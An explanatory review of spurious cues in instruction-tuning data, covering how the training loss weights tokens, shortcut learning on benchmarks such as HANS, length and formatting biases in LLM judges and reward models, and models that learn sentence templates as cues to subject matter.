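# Spurious cues in instruction-tuning data and their mitigation by rewriting

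## What counts as a spurious cue in instruction data

A spurious cue is a feature of training data that predicts the right answer, or the look of a good answer, without being what makes the answer right. Instruction data consists of instructions paired with answers, which a language model learns to imitate in order to become an assistant. A cue in this data can be a single word, as when negative film reviews contain "not" more often than positive ones, or a layout, as when nearly all the example answers are bulleted lists. A model that learns the cue in place of the task follows a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, likewise treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data and a shortcut as a property of a model that relies on it. A dataset can therefore contain a cue that a given model never learns.

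Developers train an assistant in at least two stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The resulting base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions, as some documents do. Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers) then trains the model further so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation of an instruction. The datasets for this stage differ in size and origin. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) uses three, including LIMA, which has about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and Alpaca-Cleaned, which has 52,000 pairs generated by a single OpenAI model, so any pattern in that model's output can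 recur throughout the set.

### One loss for facts and formatting

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. For an instruction $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss for an example is the sum, over the answer tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token, given the instruction and the answer so far. Training adjusts the model to reduce this sum across all the examples. Many implementations divide the sum by the number of answer tokens, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' version. The instruction tokens serve only as context and do not add to the loss.

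Suppose the instruction is "Name the capital of France" and the example answer is a bullet mark followed by "Paris", two tokens in all. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, each adds 2.30 to the loss (with natural logarithms). Raising the probability of either token to 0.5 lowers the loss by 1.61. The formula does not distinguish the token that answers the question from the one that only formats the answer. *PriFT* (2026) makes this explicit with a more general loss that weights each token's term; setting all the weights to 1 gives the standard loss.

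Tokens with equal weight in the loss do not have quite equal influence on the model. A bullet mark that opens thousands of answers pushes the model in the same direction thousands of times, while "Paris" appears in only a handful. But once the model predicts the bullet mark with near certainty, that token's loss term shrinks to almost nothing. The model would therefore probably learn a common layout with little training and retain it.

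The standard loss can be spread very unevenly across the parts of a response. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports that in a legal question-answering dataset, citation strings took 81% of the loss weight and the answers themselves 5%. When answers, citations and connecting prose were given equal shares, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score at separating the possible answers rose from 0.652 to 0.760 (0.5 is chance) on housing-law questions from the training set. Citations are hardly spurious, since lawyers want them. When the biggest boilerplate classes were instead removed from the loss, the model's recall of the right citation was 0.38, compared with 0.98 under equal shares. The experiment therefore supports a narrow claim, that the standard loss weights text by token count, regardless of importance.

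Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on answer tokens also encourages a model to memorise stock response patterns. Full weight gave the best result in only 18 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. But they measured benchmark scores and not whether models copied patterns, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

### Features that cause, predict or do neither

*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts the features of an instruction dataset by their relation to the answer. A causal feature determines the answer, as the reviewer's opinion does when the task is to label a review positive or negative. A non-predictive feature has no statistical relation to the label. Whether the review has an even number of words is probably one example. The problematic features predict the answer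 without determining it. The paper's example is the word "not", which appears more often in negative reviews but does not by itself make a review negative. A capable model tends to ignore non-predictive features and learn all the predictive ones, because they lower the loss.

The word "not" can have a causal effect on the label, though, since deleting it from "not good" flips the verdict. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such features using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, so a sentiment model should disregard it. The word "not" can score high on necessity and low on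 sufficiency, so even an ideal reader has to take account of it, but it is a mistake to treat it as enough to determine the label.

In experiments, Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature of this sort from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Any remedy should therefore stop the model from inferring a negative label from "not" alone, while leaving it able to interpret the word.

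### Cues in the instruction, regularities in the answer

An instruction-side cue is a spurious cue in the instruction or its context, such as the word "not" in a review that the model has to label. A model that relies on such a cue gives the wrong answer whenever the cue does not match the correct answer. An answer-side regularity is a surface trait that the example answers share, such as length or layout, and that the model copies by default. The resulting answer may be correct but in a form the user did not want.

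Whether such a habit is a fault depends on the use. A numbered list suits a recipe because the steps have an order, but it would read as cold in a letter of condolence, even though every item on it could be true. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to the task. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. Water in the background is a spurious feature when the task is to classify the bird, but if the task is to classify the habitat, the water becomes relevant and the bird's own traits become spurious.

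The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates, and either kind can lead to a shortcut. For example, water birds spend time on water, and people write recipes as lists. But if all the example answers are lists because the one model that produced them tends to write lists, the correlation comes from how the dataset was assembled.

Researchers use different standards for what makes a correlation objectionable. In statistics "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on that definition. The papers use other standards: a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task, that hold on new data, that a human would use, or that do no social harm. A correlation can meet one standard and fail another. The brightness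 of the night doesn't cause the tide, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. By these standards, the "not" rule fails because it will not hold on new data. The objection to the condolence list is closer to the human standard, and counting examples in the training set can't settle it because someone has to decide what the answers are for.

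### How much one word can predict

Cues on the instruction side can be counted exactly. For example, in a set of 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative, "not" might appear in 20 of the positive reviews and 60 of the negative ones.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Does not contain "not" | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

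Information gain measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label disappear once one knows whether "not" is present. With $Y$ for the label and $B$ for the presence of the word, it is

$$IG(Y,B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B)$$

where the entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$ is the uncertainty in bits. Before one looks at the review, the labels are evenly split and the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. Among the 80 reviews with "not", three quarters are negative, and the entropy of a 75–25 split is 0.8113 bits. Among the other 120, two thirds are positive, which leaves 0.9183 bits. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.4 × 0.8113 + 0.6 × 0.9183 = 0.8755 bits. The gain is therefore 1 − 0.8755 = 0.1245, or about 0.12 bits.

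The information gain is the reduction in training loss that the cue alone makes possible. If the answer is a single token, "positive" or "negative", a model that uses no information from the reviews can do no better than an average loss of 1 bit. A model that uses only whether the word "not" appears can reach 0.8755 bits.

Such a model would answer "negative" to every review with "not" and "positive" to the rest. It would be right 60 + 80 = 140 times out of 200, or 70%, without understanding what the reviewers thought. If a second collection had the counts for "not" reversed, so that 60 positive reviews and 20 negative ones contained the word, the same rule would score 30%.

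The shortcut can survive training even though a model that reads properly will beat 70% on the original set. This is partly because the cue is easier to learn than the skill. The cue also works most of the time, and the loss on those 140 reviews provides little training signal for learning anything else. Sun and colleagues give a possible example of the resulting error. After ordinary instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, labelled a favourable film review as negative. The review contained "not-so-serious", "Not a bad performance" and "don't". This single review was chosen as an illustration and cannot prove that "not" caused the error. The same tuned model classified 95.4% of a standard set of IMDB film reviews correctly.

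Their target for a clean dataset is an information gain of zero, meaning that the cue's value does not change the probability of any label. Rewriting some of the 200 reviews until "not" is equally common in positive and negative ones would achieve this. A word with zero gain can still affect the label, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out. In a set with 50 reviews each of "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", half of the reviews are positive whether or not they contain "not", so the word alone does not predict the label. But inserting or deleting it always reverses the label. Conversely, a film's title can carry information about the label in a lopsided sample without affecting the sentiment of any sentence.

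Information gain is also the wrong measure for regularities in the answers. If every example answer is a list, the layout never varies, so no feature of the instruction can make it more predictable. The information gain is zero, but the model still learns to write lists.

### From annotation artefacts to generative models

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the SNLI dataset right, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in them, which the researchers named annotation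 artefacts: "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction, and half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, list similar findings for reading comprehension and argument reasoning. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, a test set that includes examples on which known shortcuts give the wrong answer. HANS targets three shortcuts: assuming that a premise entails any sentence made of its words, any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete grammatical unit within it. Each shortcut has 10,000 sentence pairs, half of which fit it and half of which break it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though it contains every word of it. Four models with high scores on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on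 the pairs that break the shortcut, where chance is 50%. Generative models do better but still rely on shortcuts. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, report that these models pick up more complex correlations than their predecessors did, linking a feature to a label within a particular task. After ordinary tuning, their Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% on the ordinary inference test and 69.4% on HANS, where answering "entailment" every time would earn 50%. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that current models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area.

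Low scores on HANS may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than the word-overlap shortcut, because HANS relies on constructions that are rare in the training set. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. RoBERTa-large, a text classifier from before the chatbot era, classified 56.2% of the HANS pairs correctly, compared with 93.6% of the pairs from the ordinary data.

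Gururangan and colleagues also saw why such cues are awkward to remove. An artefact makes no single example wrong; the fault is in the distribution. Deleting the offending examples can simply move the problem: throw out every contradiction that contains "no", and "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels. They suggested balancing the artefacts across labels instead. Some later remedies leave the training data as they are. Reweighting the loss is one, and Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the input when the model is already in use and average its predictions over the edits. Rewriting works on the training examples themselves: a language model changes the wording, the layout or a chosen feature of an example and is supposed to keep its meaning. The main kinds are

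- rewriting answers to a fixed format for each task;
- rewriting examples until a cue predicts nothing;
- rewriting answers in the trained model's own style;
- rewriting the instruction so that it names the shortcut.

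## Length and list formatting in the example answers

Length and layout are the easiest regularities to measure in the example answers, but their effect on a model is much harder to determine because the judges who score the model often prefer long, neatly laid-out answers. Alpaca and LIMA, two instruction sets from 2023, are useful to compare because their answers differ so much in length and origin.

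### How Alpaca and LIMA got their answers

Alpaca consists of 52,000 instruction-answer pairs that a Stanford group generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) lists Alpaca's faults, which include wrong answers, invented facts, empty outputs and requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as generating an image. Alpaca's answers are much shorter than LIMA's, and a model trained on the full set tends to answer briefly too.

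The 1,000 pairs in *LIMA* come mostly from human writers, and the regularities in them are largely deliberate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted the instructions to vary widely and the answers to resemble one another. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. They removed links and images but kept lists. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". They also wrote 200 answers themselves. Many of these acknowledge the question before answering it, because preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model.

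Some of these cues may be stronger than the dataset's makers intended. The 200 wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens, compared with 334 for the answers that the researchers wrote. These articles are a fifth of the examples but supply about 53% of the answer tokens. If every answer token has equal weight in the loss, they receive more than half of the weight. The share is somewhat lower in practice because the researchers trimmed texts to 2,048 tokens.

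### Training on the thousand longest answers

Zhao and colleagues chose examples by answer length alone, a very crude criterion. They tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest answers. For comparison, they tuned the same base model on all of Alpaca, on LIMA, and on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest for quality. Two LLM judges (language models that score or compare answers), GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. Such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers gave each pair to the judge in both orders.

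With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model on 46.3% of instructions, lost on 28.3% and tied on the rest. This is surprising because the answers were selected by length alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored most of them 3.5 out of 5, so a quality filter would have removed them. With the larger Llama 2 13B, however, the LIMA model did better.

The researchers also compared the longest answers with 1,000 chosen at random from the same dataset, this time with PaLM 2 as the judge. On Alpaca, the longest answers won 72.1% of comparisons and lost 9.9%. On Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 pairs in which ChatGPT had made Alpaca's instructions more complex, they won 39.7% and lost 31.2%. On OpenHermes, which has about a million pairs from many sources, they won 84.3% and lost 5.3%. The benefit evidently depends on what else the dataset contains.

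Zhao and colleagues argue that long answers carry more information and are harder to memorise, which forces a model to learn the style of the response. The loss fell more slowly on the longest answers than on random or short ones. But a thousand long answers also contain far more text than a thousand short ones, so the comparison with random examples changes both the amount and the kind of training text. Amount alone can't explain why training on the longest thousand Alpaca answers beat training on LIMA, whose answers are on average more than twice as long.

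GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote the 1,000 long answers, following a prompt to criticize each answer and then write a better version with the same content. The prompt's suggested changes were adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words". This rewriting had no set target, whereas the ReAlign method rewrites answers to a fixed format for each task.

The researchers tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being better. The models below all start from Llama 2 7B, and lengths are measured as on the leaderboard.

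| Training data | Win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 586 |
| 1,000 highest-scored Alpaca pairs | 2.69 | 745 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 1,360 |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca answers | 3.16 | 1,810 |
| The same 1,000 after rewriting | 6.00 | 1,732 |

Rewriting nearly doubled the win rate while the model's answers became slightly shorter, so extra length cannot explain the gain. Layout could explain it, since the prompt had suggested bullet points and GPT-4 judges tend to score lists higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have corrected mistakes in the content. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't separate the causes.

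### Whether length alone explains the gain

If a judge favours long answers, a model can score higher because it has improved, become wordier, or both. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for this confound.

In the table, the LIMA model's answers are more than twice as long as those of the model trained on all of Alpaca, yet the two have the same win rate. The researchers also raised the cap on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens for their best Llama 2 7B model, trained on the rewritten answers with some added noise. The average answer length rose from 1,801 to 2,478 and the win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%, so more text did not help. However, only answers that had hit the old cap could grow, and these were already very long, so the check has little bearing on the difference between a short answer and a moderately long one.

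Another check forced the two models that gave short answers, one trained on all of Alpaca and the other on its highest-scored pairs, to write at least 150 tokens before stopping. Both judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. The comparison was hardly fair, though, because a model forced past its natural stopping point will probably add filler, which a judge may rightly mark down.

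The better test used prompts to control length, with a different base model, Mistral 7B. When the researchers asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, its answers averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on long answers. When they asked the long-answer model to be brief, its answers averaged 158 tokens, against 143 for the model trained on the highest-scored pairs. The long-answer model won both comparisons, according to both judges. It is hard to attribute this result to length, because the lengths were close and no model had to write past its natural ending.

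People preferred the long-answer model to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 judgements. They were instructed to disregard length, but people may not be able to do that on request, and the full-Alpaca model gave the shortest answers in the table.

Scores on benchmarks with fixed correct answers don't depend on taste. On a set of reasoning and factual tests, the Llama 2 7B base model averaged 53.1%. Training on either the longest or the highest-scored answers added about one point. Training on LIMA raised the average to 55.9%, and training on the rewritten answers raised it to 56.4%. On these tests, selecting by length was no better than selecting by quality score, but rewriting still helped.

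Zhao and colleagues consider all of this conclusive evidence that their results do not come from the judges' length bias. That seems too strong. The checks make it very unlikely that length is the whole explanation, but they don't measure how much of each win rate length accounts for.

### Taking length out of the judge's score

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, gave a clearer measure of the bias by changing only the prompt. They asked the same version of GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, to answer as usual, or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own usual answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Some of this gap may be deserved, since a terse answer can leave out something useful, but one sentence in the prompt shouldn't change a model's benchmark score by 41 points.

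Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preferences and then removes the part due to length. Let $m$ be the model under test, $b$ the baseline model, $x$ the instruction, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ the two answers. The predicted probability that the judge prefers $z_m$ is

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

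The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The term $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference between the models. In the length term, "std" is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly those differences affect the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off for large values, so an answer that is already much too long gains little from being even longer. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values determine how much that difficulty matters for each model.

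After fitting these values to the judge's past decisions, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting predictions over all the instructions. This average estimates what the win rate would be if both models had written answers of equal length.

Suppose the model difference is −0.5, the length coefficient is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the judge prefers the tested model's answer with a probability of logistic(0.26), about 57%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.5), about 38%, so the tested model is favored only because its answer is longer.

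The correction worked well on the prompts where the problem had appeared. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of 38 models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07. Several open models that had gone through preference training fell in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had, knowingly or not, exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

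The method sets only the length difference to zero, so lists, bold type and a confident tone can still sway the judge, although Dubois and colleagues point out that one could add other features to the regression in the same way. The method also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length. If a model writes more because the question needs more, the correction removes deserved credit along with the bias.

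Length is harder to correct for when a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by a similar amount. The length feature then barely varies across instructions, and the regression has little basis for deciding whether the wins come from length or from quality. Because the regression penalises large length coefficients, some of the length effect would probably end up in the model term and survive the correction. Without the penalty, someone could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to shortness. This trick raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty, and to 12.2% with it.

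Zhao and colleagues' AlpacaEval figures appear not to be corrected for length. Their leaderboard score for Alpaca 7B is 2.59%, which matches the 2.6% that Dubois and colleagues report before correction, not the 5.9% they report after it. The ranking in the table above might therefore change if length were controlled, particularly among models whose answers differ most in length.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

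Judges also favor some kinds of formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of answers for each formatting feature by removing the feature from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. A judge with no preference would choose each version half of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%, counting each tie as half a win.

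People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both favoured lists and bold type, GPT-4 usually more strongly, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis. Closer agreement with Chatbot Arena therefore does not prove that a benchmark is free of length bias, because the human votes contain some too.

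Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a bias. They used preference data rather than instruction data. Each example is an instruction with two answers, one marked as better. A reward model learns from these examples to predict which answer a judge would choose, and developers then train a chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers first removed every pair containing lists or bold type from a standard preference set. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs preferred the list version of an answer 51.0% of the time, close to indifference. They then added pairs that differed only in whether the answer used a list, with the list version marked as better. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about one pair in 700, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.70%, it was 77.5%. Bold type needed more examples. The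 preference for it rose from 57.5% to 61.0% when bold pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 88.0% at 0.70%. The researchers did not try this with emojis, so the emoji result applies only to existing judges.

The bias carried over to chat models. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used lists and bold type often, and training it to score higher with the biased reward models made it use them more. Even the reward model trained on data without lists or bold type had this effect. The shift was larger when the reward model scored new answers that the chat model generated throughout training, presumably because adding a list is easier than improving the content.

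The numbers don't transfer directly to instruction tuning. In the added pairs, the list is the only difference between the better answer and the worse one, so it is an unusually clean signal. An instruction example has only one answer, in which the list appears along with everything else. The evaluation problem does transfer, because the judges that score instruction-tuned models have the same biases. Habits strengthened by preference training could also get back into instruction data, because developers often collect the answers of finished chat models as training examples.

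Without any correction, a reward model trained on the full preference set chose lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting every pair with lists or bold type lowered this rate to 52.5%, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on a benchmark's reasoning questions fell from 85.1% to 81.4%. Training the reward model to separate a format score from a quality score lowered the rate almost as much, to 53.0%, with an accuracy of 89.7%. These results fit Gururangan and colleagues' warning about deletion and are a reason to look for remedies that keep the examples.

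### Is style what tuning should teach?

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which format to use with people. On this view, the example answers are mainly supposed to provide a consistent style, which would make length and layout part of their purpose rather than distortions of the results.

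As their main evidence, the researchers tuned a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters on LIMA's 1,000 examples and had crowd workers compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The workers rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer it to the same base model trained on all of Alpaca, which has 52 times as many examples. After the researchers added only 30 multi-turn conversations to the training set, the share of excellent replies in test dialogues rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. It seems much more likely that these conversations brought out an ability the model already had than that they taught it to converse.

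The evidence for what makes a good example is weaker. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either filtered or unfiltered answers from Stack Exchange. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale, which they attributed to the answers' quality. But the filters removed short answers and answers in the first person, and ChatGPT did the grading, so length and style may have accounted for much of the difference.

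Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that a good style can mislead raters. They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers also measured how closely the models matched ChatGPT's use of lists and answer length. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned Llama model also did so 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The correlation between the lengths of the model's answers and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62.

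These models had learned more than a blanket habit of writing at length, because a correlation of 0.62 means that their answers were long or short on roughly the same questions as ChatGPT's. The list figure is harder to interpret. It covers only the cases in which ChatGPT wrote a list, so a model that put everything into lists would score 100%. (Layout can also serve as a mark of the source model.)

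Accuracy, however, fell on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on the conversations lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20% to 15%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation transfers ChatGPT's style but not its factual reliability, and that people without expert knowledge easily miss the difference.

The drop may partly be an effect of style. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, usually a name or a date. A model that has learned to chat may put the right name in a paragraph and be marked wrong. The researchers suspect a conflict of this general kind between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They also trained models on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, and these models scored 22% and 27%. The models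 learned the expected answer form along with any facts the data contained, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the drop was due to form. Form can't explain a false answer, however, and the paper includes a neatly structured explanation of a machine-learning method in which every point is wrong.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gudibande and colleagues also believe that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that tuning mostly helps it use what it has already learned. They object to inferring that a model is capable because its answers are rated highly. A clear format helps the user find the answer if the base model has learned it, but makes a wrong answer more convincing if it hasn't. A preference study can't distinguish the two cases unless the human or model judges check the facts.

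These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models well behind current ones. Later work has mostly questioned the hypothesis itself. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with a few examples or a good prompt shows only that superficial methods partly work, and tries to measure how much of what a model learns in alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the dispute to undefined terms, including "knowledge", "capabilities" and the "subdistribution of formats" that tuning is supposed to select. Supporters have relied on results from small datasets, from changes to few of a model's parameters and from prompting alone, which support different claims. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity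 by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

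## Sentence patterns that stand in for subject matter

A model can learn to link the grammar of an instruction to its subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* studies this link through syntactic templates, which are sequences of part-of-speech tags that occur frequently in a dataset. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most questions of this form ask for a country, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever the form appears. In the paper's example, a model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

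A template is a spurious cue for a subject area when it is much more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose a tenth of a dataset is about geography, and a certain template appears in 40% of the geography questions and nowhere else. The template appears in only 4% of the whole dataset, but every question that uses it is about geography. Knowing the subject narrows down the answer. For example, "Paris" suggests "France" in a geography question and "croissant" in one about food.

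### One sentence pattern for each relation

To test whether models learn such a cue, the researchers built a training set in which grammar and subject always went together. They took pairs of names and facts from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, covering 17 relations (country, occupation and genre, for example) in four subject areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own template. The sentence for countries was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". Every sentence claims only that two things are associated, because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the subject.

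The researchers then tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 of these examples and had the models supply the second half of each pair. They used five wordings in the test. For the country relation, these were

- exact, the sentence from training;
- synonym, "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to";
- antonym, "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with";
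- disfluent, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under";
- paraphrase, "a fundamental association exists between" the two, after an introductory clause.

All of the wordings except the paraphrase keep the template. The researchers also tried each wording with a sentence from a different subject area. For example, they asked for the country of Paris in a sentence built like those about genre, and still counted "France" as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models, first with the relation's own sentence and then with one from another subject.

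| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonym | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonym | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the exact wording, switching to another subject's sentence pattern lowered scores by 41 to 54 points. The base models' scores fell by 45 to 57 points. The drop persisted in larger models and in models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows that models can learn to use the form of a sentence as a cue to its subject.

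Whether using the cue was a mistake is less clear. The sentences are so vague that only their form indicates which relation the researchers mean. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" to complete, it wrote "province". The expected answer was "Spain", but a person who had never seen the training set might well have written "province" too.

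The results also don't show that the models learned the part-of-speech sequence. If they had, the disfluent sentences should have worked about as well as the exact ones, because they have the same tags. Instead, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a poor guide to how these models usually behaved. The models may have learned a frame of small, common words rather than a grammatical pattern, since the antonym sentence keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". The paraphrase results also suggest that the models didn't rely on the part-of-speech sequence alone. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 34 points when the paraphrase came from another subject, although neither paraphrase contains a trained template.

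The researchers take the high antonym scores as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But "lack a superficial detachment" roughly means "be attached", so this antonym sentence hardly reverses the meaning of the original. Another of their examples is a better test, since it says that "Common ignorance suggests that" one thing "rarely connects to" the other.

### FLAN and the search for the cue in existing models

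FLAN is an obvious place to look for such cues outside the laboratory. It turned existing language-processing datasets into instruction data by inserting each example into one of a fixed set of templates, which here are actual text with blanks rather than sequences of tags. Each task has its own set of templates, so the wording is correlated with the task by construction.

The researchers tested four models on tasks from the FLAN portion of the training data for Tülu 3, an open model. They wrote synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of the FLAN wordings. They did not know which wording had accompanied which example in training, so they used each model's answers to sort the prompts. If a model labelled a tweet correctly with wordings 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, they counted 1, 2 and 4 as in-domain for that tweet and 3 and 5 as cross-domain. They dropped any example that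 the model got right with every wording.

On Sentiment140, a set of tweets to label as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with synonyms of its in-domain wordings and 48% with synonyms of the cross-domain ones. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 44% and GPT-4o from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33%. On e-SNLI, an inference task, scores fell by 15 points for OLMo, 31 for GPT-4o-mini, 23 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama. The researchers think Llama had memorised the e-SNLI examples.

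This method can produce a gap even without any link between grammar and subject. The in-domain wordings are by definition those on which the model succeeded. If it failed on wording 3 because the sentence was awkward, it will probably fail on a close synonym of wording 3 for the same reason. The gap therefore shows that the models are sensitive to wording, which could have many causes.

The Sentiment140 samples also look very small. After rounding, GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are all multiples of one eighth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. If each group had only eight or nine prompts, a single answer would change a score by more than ten percentage points.

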